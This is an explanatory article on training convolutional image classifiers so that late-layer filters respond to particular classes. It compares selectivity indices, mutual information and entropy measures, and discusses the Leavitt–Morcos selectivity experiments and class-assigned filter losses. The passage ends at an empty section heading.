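# Training classifiers so that different high-level filters respond to different classes

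## Filters, classes and how to measure what a filter responds to

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or car. For most of the 2010s, the standard design was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each contain many small pattern detectors called filters. A training procedure adjusts the filters until the network labels pictures correctly, but the usual procedure doesn't specify what any single filter should detect. Researchers who examine trained networks tend to find that filters in the later layers respond to mixtures of classes.

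One way to train filters to respond to different classes is to add a second term to the loss that training minimises. Most experiments with such terms date from 2016 to 2024 and used networks that are small by 2026 standards. The methods differ a good deal, but they all act on the same basic parts of the network.

### From pixels to class scores

A filter is a small block of numbers, its weights. The network lays the block over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write this as

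activation at a position = max(w · x, 0)

where w stands for the filter's weights and x for the patch at that position. The network then repeats the calculation at every other position. The resulting grid of activations is the filter's feature map, with high values where the pattern is present and zeros where it is absent. The next layer takes the whole stack of feature maps as its input, so its filters detect patterns of patterns.

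After the last convolutional layer the network holds one feature map per filter, typically somewhere between 64 and 2,048 of them. Global average pooling shrinks each map to a single number, its average. What remains of the picture is a short list saying how strongly each filter responded overall, with the positions gone. The score for a class is then a weighted sum of that list, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues set out in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015):

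score for cat = (cat weight of filter 1 × pooled activation of filter 1) + (cat weight of filter 2 × pooled activation of filter 2) + …

Each filter in the last layer has one weight for every class. The final step, the softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

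### The loss, and what an added term does to it

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is largest when the network is confident in a wrong class. If the picture above shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. If it shows a car, the loss is −ln 0.09, or about 2.41.

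The notes for Stanford's course CS231n, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the network as a single differentiable function from pixels to class scores. Differentiable means that one can calculate, for every weight in every filter, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. These rates make up the gradient, and training uses them to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

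With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. For the cat picture, that gives −0.33 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for car. The gradient for a filter at the top of the network is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the filter's weight for that class. A filter with weights of +1 for cat, +1 for dog and −1 for car therefore has a gradient of −0.33 + 0.24 − 0.09 = −0.18. Because the gradient is negative, a stronger response to this picture would lower the loss, so training strengthens the response. A dog picture with the cat and dog scores swapped also gives −0.18. Training therefore strengthens the filter's response to both animals, and nothing in ordinary training makes it respond to only one of them.

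An added term supplies such a force. The quantity to minimise becomes

total loss = cross-entropy + (weight of the term × added term)

and because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, every filter now gets two pushes at once. Suppose the added term penalises our filter for responding to dogs. On a dog picture cross-entropy pushes the activation up, the added term pushes it down, and the weight of the term decides which push is larger. The contest also shifts as training goes on. Once the network labels dogs with near certainty, the gradient from cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, while the added term may pull as hard as before. It can then take the dog response away from this filter, up to the point where the network starts getting dogs wrong again or some other filter has taken over the work. Both pushes also travel down through the filter into the layers that feed it, so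 a term on one layer changes earlier filters too.

### Why the late layers, and why their filters mix classes

Early filters detect features such as edges and patches of colour, and an edge is not specific to any class. Lin and colleagues point out that filters in higher layers cover larger regions of the original image and combine lower-level concepts into higher-level ones, so only later layers can detect features as specific as a beak or a wheel.

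Measurements mostly show that filters and neurons in deeper layers are more class-specific. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how much more strongly each filter responds to one class than to others. They tested an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (well over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), and this selectivity increased with depth in both. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, studied simpler networks without convolution. Averaged over 50 training runs on handwritten digits, single neurons in the deeper layer carried more information about the class than those in the shallower layer. The pattern was weaker in their CIFAR-10 networks, where the information rose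 only slightly from the second to the fourth hidden layer. The paper attributes this to many inactive or uninformative neurons.

There is also a practical reason to focus on the last convolutional layer. Each filter there affects the class scores only through one weight per class, so if a filter responds only to cats, its role in the decision is easy to describe. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) apply their method to this layer in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*.

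They also gave the problem the name used in this literature, filter-class entanglement. It means that each filter serves several classes and each class draws on many filters. Elsewhere, especially in work on language models, the usual word is polysemanticity. The two terms are close, but I don't think they are identical in every use, since polysemanticity tends to mean that one unit responds to *unrelated* things.

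A filter that detects wheels in cars, trucks and buses counts as entangled because three classes share it, even though it has a single clear meaning.

Part of the entanglement comes from the loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the weighted sum of all filters, so two filters that each respond half to cats and half to cars can do as well as one for cats and one for cars, provided that other filters distinguish cats from cars. The rest comes from the classes themselves. Liang and colleagues concede that several classes commonly share one high-level feature, so they let each filter respond to one or a few classes instead of strictly one.

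This kind of sharing also occurs outside image networks. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, examined an audio model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, trained on unlabeled recordings. The neurons most specific to classical music and those most specific to jazz overlapped more than the neurons for other pairs of genres. Neurons for train sounds in one dataset overlapped with neurons for wind in another, probably because recordings of trains often have wind in the background. An added term that forbids all sharing would have to work against real similarities in the data like these.

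A network's design can also force feature maps to match classes. Lin and colleagues gave their last layer one feature map per class, ten for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100, and fed the average of each map straight into the softmax. This did not reduce accuracy. The error on CIFAR-10 was 10.41%, compared with 11.59% when a fully connected layer replaced the pooling, or 10.88% when that layer had dropout (randomly switching off units during training). But the pooled maps in this design are the class scores, and the filters just below them can mix classes as freely as before, so the design mostly moves the question of whether filters match classes down a layer.

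### One class, one part, or merely different

People who want "specialised" filters may want any of three things, and a method that delivers one of them need not deliver the others.

Researchers may want each filter to respond to one class. A filter specific to cats responds strongly to images of cats and weakly to images of other classes, but it may respond to ears, tails and whiskers alike, or even to the sofas that cats often sit on.

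Researchers may instead want each filter to respond to one object part, such as the head of a cat. Testing this requires separate measures, because a pooled average doesn't show where in the picture the filter responds. A part filter need not be class-specific, as the wheel detector shows. Some methods aim for both, so that each filter responds to one part of one class.

Researchers may instead want only filters that differ from each other. A diversity term penalises two filters for detecting the same thing but doesn't specify what each should detect. Sixty-four filters could fully satisfy it while each responds to a different mixture of ten classes. Conversely, six filters that all respond only to the same cat's ear are fully class-specific, but five of them are redundant.

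Liang and colleagues measured how much class-specific filters differ from one another. They assigned filters to classes before training, using six per class plus four shared ones in ResNet20 (a common small 20-layer network with shortcuts between layers) and 25 per class plus six shared ones in the older AlexNet. After training, they compared the filters' weights by cosine similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated filters and 1 for filters pointing the same way. Filters of different classes were nearly unrelated. Filters of the same class stayed highly correlated, so there was still a good deal of repetition within each class, which they attribute to features that occur together in the same pictures.

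### The class selectivity index

Most measures of class-specificity start from class means. Take one filter, pool its feature map for each picture, and average the results over all pictures of a class. Morcos and colleagues adapted a score from neuroscience, where researchers had long used similar indices to describe what single brain cells respond to:

selectivity index = (highest class mean − mean of the other class means) / (highest class mean + mean of the other class means)

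It runs from 0, for a filter with the same mean in every class, to 1, for a filter active in one class only.

Suppose a filter has class means of 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for car. The highest is 6 and the other two average 1.5, so the index is 4.5 / 7.5 = 0.6. A filter with means of 3, 3 and 3 scores 0. A third filter has means of 4, 4 and 0. The highest is 4 and the other two average 2, so the index is only 2 / 6 = 0.33, even though the filter separates animals from cars perfectly if it fires for every cat and dog and never for a car. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index.

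The index depends heavily on the number of classes. For a filter that responds equally to k classes out of C and not at all to the rest, the index is (C − k) / (C + k − 2). Two classes out of three give 0.33, two out of ten give 0.8, and ten out of 1,000 give 0.98. A filter shared by ten classes can therefore have a very high index on a dataset the size of ImageNet, and an index from a ten-class experiment is not directly comparable with one from a thousand-class experiment.

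The index is also more sensitive to the average of the other classes than to the highest mean. In the filter with means 6, 2 and 1, raising the cat mean by 0.1 raises the index by about 0.005, while lowering the average of the other classes by 0.1 raises it by about 0.022, four times as much. The ratio between the two effects equals the highest mean divided by the average of the others. A training term that rewards a high index will therefore tend to reduce a filter's weaker responses more than it increases the strongest. The overall strength of the response does not affect the index, so means of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01 also score 0.6.

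### Mutual information and class entropy

Mutual information handles the animals-versus-cars filter better. It measures how much knowing a filter's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and it is zero when the activation gives no information about the class. Liang and colleagues use it to score a whole layer. For each filter and each class, they compute the mutual information between the filter's pooled activation and whether the picture belongs to that class. They then take each filter's highest value and average these over all filters.

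With cats, dogs and cars equally common, a filter that fires for every cat and nothing else scores 0.64 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A filter that fires for every cat and dog but never for cars also scores 0.64, and its best-matching class is car, because the score treats not firing as just as informative as firing. This makes the score a reasonable measure of what one can learn from the filter, but an awkward measure of whether the filter detects one class. One cannot compute the score for the 6, 2, 1 filter from its class means alone, since it depends on how much the activations for cats and dogs overlap from picture to picture.

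The two measures can move in opposite directions in real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training. The networks with batch normalisation had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information.

The mutual information score also has a ceiling, which is the entropy of the yes-or-no label for whether an image belongs to the class. With ten equally common classes the ceiling is 0.33 nats, and the ordinary ResNet20 that Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.11, about a third of that. With 1,000 equally common classes the ceiling falls to 0.008. In the same paper, they report a score of 0.63 for their own network on ImageNet, far above this ceiling, so the sampling or the scaling must have been different there. It is therefore best not to compare scores from different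 datasets.

Amjad and colleagues noticed that a neuron which picks out one class among many can have low mutual information however well it does so. They proposed Kullback-Leibler selectivity instead. It uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between distributions, to compare a neuron's outputs within one class with its outputs over all pictures, and keeps the largest gap over classes. For a perfect one-class detector, this value grows with the number of classes instead of shrinking. It still does not distinguish a neuron that fires for exactly one class from one that is silent for exactly one class.

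The third kind of measure quantifies how widely a filter's activity is spread over the classes. Kawamura and colleagues adapted theirs from work on language models. For each class they take the share of recordings on which a neuron has a positive activation. They divide these shares by their total so that they sum to one, then compute the entropy, which is minus the sum of each share times its logarithm. The entropy is 0 if the neuron fires for only one class, and the logarithm of the number of classes if it fires equally often for all. To find class-specific neurons, they discarded the least active 5% of neurons, kept the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy, and from these took the ones with the highest firing rates for particular classes.

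Firing rates don't measure how strongly a filter responds. If the filter with means 6, 2 and 1 is even faintly active on every picture, its firing rate is 100% for every class and its entropy is at its maximum. Applying the same formula to the class means instead gives the following for the three example filters.

| Class means (cat, dog, car) | Selectivity index (higher = more specific) | Entropy of the class means, in nats (lower = more specific) |
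|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The index and entropy rank the first and last filters in opposite orders. The filter that leans towards cats is more specific by the index, while the filter that doesn't respond to cars at all is more specific by entropy. Both rankings are valid, because the index measures how far one class stands above the average of the rest and entropy measures how few classes share the activity. A paper that reports only one of them is therefore choosing a definition of "specific".

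### Which measures can go into a loss

A measure needs a useful gradient to serve as an added term in the loss, so that a small change in a filter's weights produces a small change in the score. The selectivity index has one because it consists of averages, a maximum and a division, and its only kinks come where two classes tie for the highest mean. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) chose it partly for this reason in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, and put its average over filters directly into the loss. They also added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a filter never fires.

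Measures based on counts are unsuitable for training by gradient descent because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The entropy of Kawamura and colleagues counts recordings with an activation above zero, so raising an activation from 0.3 to 0.4 doesn't change the count. The mutual information measure of Amjad and colleagues has the same problem because it first reduces each neuron's output to one bit, on or off. Liang and colleagues compute their mutual information score with a routine from the software library scikit-learn, which estimates it from distances between neighbouring data points and passes no gradient back to the network. They use the score to evaluate trained networks and a different mechanism to train them.

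Another counting measure is precision, the share of a filter's most activating pictures that belong to the most common class among them. Leavitt and Morcos used it to check their own index, and they give an example in which the two differ. A filter that activates for ten cat pictures and nothing else has an index of 1, but its precision over the top 1,000 pictures is only 0.11.

A smooth approximation is often enough. Entropy computed from class means has a gradient wherever the means are positive, and a gentle S-shaped curve can replace a hard on-off threshold. Recomputing class means over the full dataset at every training step takes too much computation, so Leavitt and Morcos compute the index on each minibatch, the small set of images the network processes between updates. With 256 images and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, each class mean is an average over about 26 images, so the index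 used in training is noisier than the one they report, which they calculate over the entire test set.

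## Rewarding every filter for preferring one class

The most direct way to train for class-specific filters is to put the class selectivity index itself into the loss. Leavitt and Morcos, in the final version of their paper (2021), minimise

total loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity index

where α is the weight of the term. A positive α rewards filters for preferring one class, and a negative α penalises them for it. They average the index over the filters within each layer first and then over the layers, because deeper layers have more filters and would otherwise dominate. In ResNet18, an 18-layer network of the same family as ResNet20, the early layers have 64 filters and the last ones 512, so a single early filter counts eight times as much as a single late one. The term covers all the hidden convolutional layers but leaves out the class scores, which have to be class-specific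 anyway.

Because the index never exceeds 1, the size of α is easy to judge. A network that assigns equal probability to each of 200 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 200, or about 5.3. At α = 5, raising the mean index from 0.35 to 1 would lower the total loss by 3.25, more than half of that cross-entropy. At α = 0.1, the same change would lower the loss by only 0.065.

### The gradient mostly silences other classes

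Call a filter's highest class mean a and the average of its other class means b. The index is then (a − b) / (a + b), and the quotient rule gives its two slopes:

slope for a = [(a + b) − (a − b)] / (a + b)² = 2b / (a + b)²

slope for b = [−(a + b) − (a − b)] / (a + b)² = −2a / (a + b)²

For the filter with means of 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for car, a is 6 and b is 1.5. The slopes for a and b are 0.053 and −0.213, the same fourfold difference in size as before, and this ratio grows as the filter becomes more selective. Once b reaches zero, the slope for a is also zero, so the term no longer strengthens the filter's response to cats.

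The push on b is divided equally among all the other classes, however strongly the filter responds to each. With three classes, dog and car each get half of it, −0.107, which is still twice the push on cat. With 200 classes and the same a and b, each of the other 199 would get only about −0.001. If a filter responds to cats and almost as much to dogs, the term therefore pushes down its response to dogs no more than its response to any other non-cat class. With many classes, the filter's index can be raised more easily by reducing its responses to everything except cats and dogs, so the term is poorly suited to separating two similar classes.

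### Nothing in the term spreads filters over the classes

Each filter's index depends on that filter alone. If all 64 filters in a layer respond only to cats, each has an index of 1 and the term has its best possible value. The term has the same value if each filter responds to only one class and the filters are spread evenly across the classes.

Only the classification loss discourages the filters from all preferring the same class. With ten equally common classes, a network whose last filters all detect cats can recognise cats but has to guess among the other nine classes. Its cross-entropy can't fall below 0.9 × ln 9, or 1.98, compared with 2.30 for guessing among all ten, so training can lower the loss a lot by giving some filters other classes. But cross-entropy doesn't require every class to have a filter. Nine perfect detectors are enough for ten classes, because the network can label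 a picture as a truck whenever none of the nine responds. The filters also don't have to be divided evenly, so one class may end up with 30 filters and another with one.

A further term could reward coverage directly. The one below is only an illustration, and Leavitt and Morcos did not use anything like it. For each filter, divide every class mean by the sum of the filter's class means, which gives each class a share of that filter's activity. Then average the shares over all filters in the layer and compute their entropy:

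coverage = −Σ (average share of class c) × ln(average share of class c)

total loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity index − β × coverage

The sum runs over the classes, and β is the weight of the new term. With three classes and three filters that all respond only to cats, the average shares are 1, 0 and 0, and the coverage is 0. With one filter per class, the shares are all one third and the coverage is ln 3, or 1.10, which is the maximum. Coverage is also 1.10 when all three filters respond equally to every class, so the selectivity term is needed to distinguish these last two cases.

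Even the two together can't make each filter respond to exactly one class and still cover every class when a layer has fewer filters than classes. Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, has 200 classes, and the early layers of ResNet18 have 64 filters. If every filter in such a layer responded to exactly one class, pictures from at least 136 classes would activate no filter in that layer. Later layers could not tell those classes apart unless a shortcut carried the information past it.

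### What happened to accuracy

Before this experiment, researchers had mostly studied selectivity by ablation. Morcos and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on new pictures was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how selective its filters were. Leavitt and Morcos point out a weakness of ablation, which is that it removes a filter from a network that was trained with that filter in place. Removing a filter also has little effect if other filters do the same job. Changing selectivity during training avoids both problems.

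They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 pixels square, and two networks on CIFAR-10: ResNet20 and a slightly trimmed VGG16, an older 16-layer design without shortcuts. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies from different random starting weights. They also trained ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, but with only five copies per setting. The minibatches for ResNet18 held 4,096 pictures, about 20 per class, so the class means in the training signal were about as noisy as in the CIFAR-10 runs.

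| Network and dataset | Mean index with no added term | When the term penalises selectivity | When the term rewards selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Accuracy rises from 51.57% to 53.60% at α = −1, where the index is 0.22 | Accuracy falls at every tested strength, to about 25% at α = 5 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | No loss with the index 2.5 times lower, about 2 points lost with it 20 times lower | About 5 points lost by α = 0.7 |
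| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.5 points lost with the index 5 times lower, about 1 point with it 10 times lower | A significant loss already at α = 0.1 |

Rewarding selectivity also lowered ResNet50's accuracy, and penalising it raised that network's accuracy by more than a point. ResNet18's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount even at α = 0.1, where the selectivity term can contribute only a tiny amount to the training loss. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that ordinary training already takes networks to the point where more selectivity sharply reduces accuracy.

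Negative values of α could lower the mean index a good deal before accuracy fell. ResNet18 was more accurate than usual at every tested α from −0.1 to −2.5. At α = −3 its accuracy returned to its usual level, although the mean index had fallen to 0.12, a third of its usual value. Accuracy got steadily worse only beyond α = −3.5. ResNet20 had its first significant loss of accuracy at α = −1, with the index down to 0.07. Moderate values of α could also slow training. ResNet18 normally needed about 35 epochs (passes through the training pictures) to come within 5% of its best accuracy, but it needed up to 51 with α between −2 and 1.

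The evidence that rewarding selectivity does harm is stronger than the evidence that penalising it helps. The harm appeared in all four networks, but the benefit appeared only on Tiny ImageNet and disappeared when Leavitt and Morcos replaced the index with a related measure called d′. This measure has the same numerator, a − b, but divides it by the typical spread of activations from picture to picture, so it reflects how reliably a filter separates its preferred class as well as how well it does so on average. Rewarding d′ quickly lowered accuracy. Penalising it had milder effects but did not improve ResNet18 at all.

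### Whether the penalty removed selectivity or hid it

A network could satisfy the penalty while keeping its class-specific information in combinations of filters. Suppose filter 1 has a class mean of 1 for both cat and dog, and filter 2 has means of 1 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Their indices are 0 and 0.33. But filter 1 minus filter 2 gives 0 for cat and 0.5 for dog, which is a perfect dog detector, and the next layer can compute that subtraction with two weights. If this were all that happened, the experiment would be weak evidence about whether networks need selectivity.

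Leavitt and Morcos first tested whether the penalty only remixed the filters by using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear combinations of one network's filters that match linear combinations of another's. The resulting distance is zero when one set of activations is only a rotated or linearly remixed version of the other. Because networks with different random starting weights never match exactly, they needed a baseline, so they measured the distance between every pair of the 20 penalised networks at a given α (190 pairs). They then measured the distance from each penalised network to each ordinary one (400 pairs). If the penalty only remixed the filters, the two sets of distances should be about equal. The distances to ordinary networks were larger at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at every strength except α = −0.1 in ResNet18. The gap also grew as the penalty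 got stronger.

This shows that the penalised networks had learned something different, but not that the difference was hidden selectivity. The second test looked for that directly. For each layer, an optimiser searched for the set of mutually perpendicular combinations of filters with the highest mean index. The combinations had to be perpendicular because otherwise the search could have returned the most selective one repeatedly. The researchers ran the search on one set of pictures and measured the result on another.

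The highest selectivity index the search found for combinations of filters fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations as well as in single filters. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best combinations were about equally selective whatever the penalty. These layers, just below the class scores, therefore seem to have kept class-specific directions even when single filters no longer lined up with them. Most people who want class-specific filters would also put them in the later layers. Leavitt and Morcos call the search result an upper bound, but the search covered only perpendicular combinations, and the next layer of a network can use any combination.

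### Other explanations for the harm

Rewarding selectivity might lower accuracy indirectly, by producing dead filters. The reward mainly pushes activations down, so it could push some filters to zero on every picture. A dead filter's gradient is zero everywhere, so training can't revive it, and the network is in effect smaller. ResNet20 did accumulate dead filters, roughly in proportion to α. But ResNet18's accuracy also collapsed, even though it had almost no dead filters below α = 30 and never more than 3%. Leavitt and Morcos then retrained ResNet20 with an activation function that multiplies negative sums by a fixed fraction instead of replacing them with zero, which removed every dead filter. The largest fraction they tried, 0.5, improved accuracy slightly at the higher values of α, but accuracy still fell catastrophically as α rose.

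A filter can also get a high index by being inactive for nearly all pictures and responding weakly to a few. In ResNet18, filters that were inactive on at least half the pictures made up more than 10% of the total only at α = 10 and above, well beyond the point where accuracy had dropped by more than four points. In ResNet20 at α = 0.7, most filters were active on over 80% of pictures, although accuracy had dropped by about five points. This rules out widespread inactivity as the main cause of the accuracy loss. Widespread weak activation could still be the cause, because the check counts any activation above zero. But the term is meant to lower responses to other classes, so weak responses would be part of the intervention rather than an artefact.

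The index always takes the currently highest class mean as a, so before training, a filter's preferred class depends on random weights. Leavitt and Morcos found that practically every filter changed its preferred class at least once, at every strength of the reward, so the reward rarely locked filters into their initial preferences. In ResNet18, the number of changes fell once α reached 0.3, but accuracy had already suffered at 0.1 and 0.2, where the number was about the same as in ordinary training. Raising α gradually over the first five epochs reduced the damage slightly, which suggests that the reward does some of its harm, but not most of it, by steering the network badly at the start.

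They also restricted the term to particular layers. Rewarding selectivity in only the first three layers hurt accuracy in both ResNet18 and ResNet20, and so did rewarding it in only the last three. The second result is more surprising, because the class scores just above those layers are class-specific by definition. Penalising selectivity worked better in the first three layers than in the last three, where it improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, and only over a narrow range of α, and reduced ResNet20's. So selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, early in a network. Methods that report little or no loss of accuracy mostly act on one late layer and control which classes a filter may serve, and this term does neither.

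None of these checks measured how many classes the filters covered between them. The harm could therefore still come from classes that no filter prefers, especially in layers with fewer filters than classes. Later work provides weak evidence for this. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) applied the same term to ResNet50 on the full ImageNet and counted how often the network predicted each class. Both rewarding and penalising selectivity made the network over-predict certain classes during the first few epochs, but the imbalance then disappeared. Predictions are only indirect evidence about filters. The penalty also had the same effect as the reward, which suggests that any disturbance to early training may be enough to cause it.

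Ranadive and colleagues also found no benefit from rewarding selectivity in the early epochs, which extends the original result to a larger dataset. Leavitt and Morcos both co-wrote this paper too, so it is not an independent replication.

### A high index does not make a filter a good detector

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, dispute the index itself. They measured thousands of units in an ordinary AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In the second-to-last layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had an index above 0.9. One unit in the layer before had an index of 0.92 and looked like a detector for monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed one. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch butterflies in the dataset that the network had classified correctly, and another 72 did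 not activate the unit at all. When the activation threshold was low enough to include most of the butterflies, over 99% of the pictures above it showed something else.

That last figure partly reflects how rare butterflies were. They made up less than 0.2% of the pictures, so even a moderate share of the others would far outnumber them. The low share of butterflies at the strict threshold is harder to explain this way. Gale and colleagues also found poor hit rates or many false alarms in the other highly selective units.

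This is partly because the index depends on the number of classes. An index of 0.9 means that a is 19 times b. With ten classes, the preferred class then accounts for 19/28 of the summed class means, or 68%. With 200 classes it accounts for 9%, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, less than 2%. An ImageNet filter can therefore have an index of 0.9 while almost all of its activity comes from other classes. The index also uses only averages, so it can't distinguish a filter that responds to every butterfly from one that responds very strongly to a few.

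Leavitt and Morcos checked their term against other measures. In ResNet18, precision and mutual information rose and fell with the index. In ResNet20, they stopped following it reliably under strong rewards, probably because some filters had almost stopped activating. Their networks therefore had more selective filters by several measures, but this does not amount to having a reliable detector for each class. The experiments show that rewarding every filter for a high index lowers accuracy, but not whether filters that reliably detect their class would also lower it.

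### Robustness, and what the result means for interpretation

Selectivity affects accuracy on altered pictures as well as clean ones. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found that networks with lower selectivity were more robust to natural distortions such as blur and noise, while those with higher selectivity were more robust to adversarial attacks, in which someone who knows the network's weights makes small changes to a picture to force a wrong label. Rewarding selectivity therefore has a benefit, although for most uses blurry photographs are a more common problem than attackers with access to the weights.

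The original paper acknowledges that all its experiments used convolutional networks for image classification, and that the results might depend on peculiarities of the benchmark datasets. It also acknowledges that networks trained with the term may solve the task differently from ordinary ones. In that case, the experiments show that a network can do without selective filters, but not that the selective filters in an ordinary network are unused.

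Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), a plain-language summary the researchers wrote for their employer, nevertheless argues that if a network can recognise cats just as well without cat neurons, then looking for cat neurons is the wrong way to understand such networks. It recommends studying large groups of neurons together. This is a good reason for caution with ordinary networks, where nobody knows beforehand whether the cat filters matter. The argument is much weaker for a network deliberately trained to recognise cats through cat filters. Whether other networks can manage without such filters is irrelevant in that case, and ablation can test whether this network relies on them.

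## Reserving groups of filters for particular classes before training

If training rewards filters for being selective without assigning them classes, some classes may end up with no filter. The most direct remedy is to divide the filters among the classes before training and add a loss term that penalises departures from this assignment. For example, filters 1 and 2 might be assigned to cats, 3 and 4 to dogs, and 5 and 6 to cars. Every class then has filters from the start, and anyone who inspects the network later knows which class each filter was meant to detect.

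The best-known losses of this kind date from 2016 to 2020. Researchers designed them mainly to improve accuracy, so they tested the network's image classifications much more carefully than they tested whether each filter responded to its assigned class.

### Comparing a layer with an ideal code

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Discriminative Features via Label Consistent Neural Network*, assign every neuron in a late layer to one class. They then write down what the layer should ideally output for each picture, which is 1 for the neurons of the correct class and 0 for all the others. With the division above, the ideal code for a cat picture is q = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). They minimise

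total loss = cross-entropy + α × ‖q − Ax‖²

where x is the list of the layer's activations, α is the weight of the term, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences, entry by entry. A is a square table of numbers that the network learns along with its other weights. It converts the activations into a new list of the same length, and only this new list has to match the code.

The table A weakens the link between neurons and classes. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for both cats and dogs, and neuron 2 has an activation of 1 for dogs only. A row of A that subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, so the penalty for that entry is zero even though neuron 1 responds to both animals. The class labels therefore apply to the outputs of A, and a single neuron can still respond to several classes.

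The paper's measurements fit this reading. Jiang and colleagues trained a 16-layer VGG network to recognise 101 actions in video, with about 40 of the layer's 4,096 neurons assigned to each action. The outputs of A peaked sharply at the right class. The paper also gives the entropy of the underlying neurons' average activations for two of the actions. The entropy would be about 5.3 bits if only the 40 assigned neurons were active, and 12 bits if all 4,096 were equally active. It ranged from 10.17 to 11.35 bits with ordinary training and from 9.37 to 11.02 bits with the added term, so both actions still used hundreds of neurons or more. Jiang and colleagues state that their method doesn't prohibit classes from sharing neurons.

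### Scoring each class by its own filters

Wang, Morariu and Davis (2016), in *Learning a Discriminative Filter Bank within a CNN for Fine-grained Recognition*, do without the learned table. They add a bank of new filters on top of a late layer, with k filters for each class. Each filter examines one position at a time, which in their VGG network covers a patch of 92 by 92 pixels. A class's group score is the average, over its k filters, of each filter's highest activation anywhere in the picture:

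s_c = (1/k) × Σ_j max_p F_j(p)

side loss = −ln(e^s_y / Σ_c e^s_c)

Here F_j(p) is the activation of filter j at position p, j runs over the filters of class c, and y is the correct class. The side loss is ordinary cross-entropy with group scores in place of class scores. The network also has a main branch that classifies from the whole picture and a second branch that classifies from the filter bank, each with its own cross-entropy loss. The total loss is the sum of those two losses plus 0.1 times the side loss, and k is 10.

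There are no learnable parameters between the filters and the group scores, so the network can lower the side loss only by changing the filters or the layers below them. Each filter is scored by its highest activation, so it has to find its patch only once. When Wang and colleagues used each filter's average activation instead, accuracy on bird pictures fell from 85.8% to 80.4%. They do average across the filters in a group, because taking the maximum there would train only the strongest filter.

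With the six filters above, k is 2. Suppose filter 2, which belongs to the cat group, starts responding more strongly to dogs than to cats. Its highest activation falls from 3 to 1 on a cat picture and rises from 1 to 3 on a dog picture.

| Picture | Cat filters (1, 2) | Dog filters (3, 4) | Car filters (5, 6) | Group scores | Side loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, before the drift | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.17 |
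| Cat, after the drift | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 |
| Dog, before the drift | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.17 |
| Dog, after the drift | 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.35 |

After the drift, the cat picture has group scores of 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier softmax example, so the gradient for the cat group's score is again −0.33. Each cat filter gets half of it, so training strengthens filter 2's response to cats. On the dog picture, the cat group has a probability of 0.26, so filter 2 gets a gradient of +0.13, which weakens its response to dogs. On a car picture that hardly activates the cat filters, the gradient would be much smaller. The side loss therefore gives the largest gradients where the network confuses two classes, whereas the selectivity index spreads its gradient evenly over all the other classes.

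However, the loss constrains the group as a whole, so one filter can make up for another. If filter 1 raised its response to cats from 3 to 5, and both dog filters raised theirs to dogs from 3 to 4, the side loss would be 0.17 on the cat picture and 0.14 on the dog picture. These losses are no higher than before the drift, even though the cat group still contains a dog detector.

With random starting weights, the group scores could shrink towards the same constant for every class, and the branch that takes the filter bank's output failed to converge. Wang and colleagues therefore took the patches with the strongest activations from each class's training pictures, sorted them into ten clusters, and used the centre of each cluster as one filter's starting weights. This tied the filters to particular classes before the side loss had any effect.

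### Spreading a group over the picture

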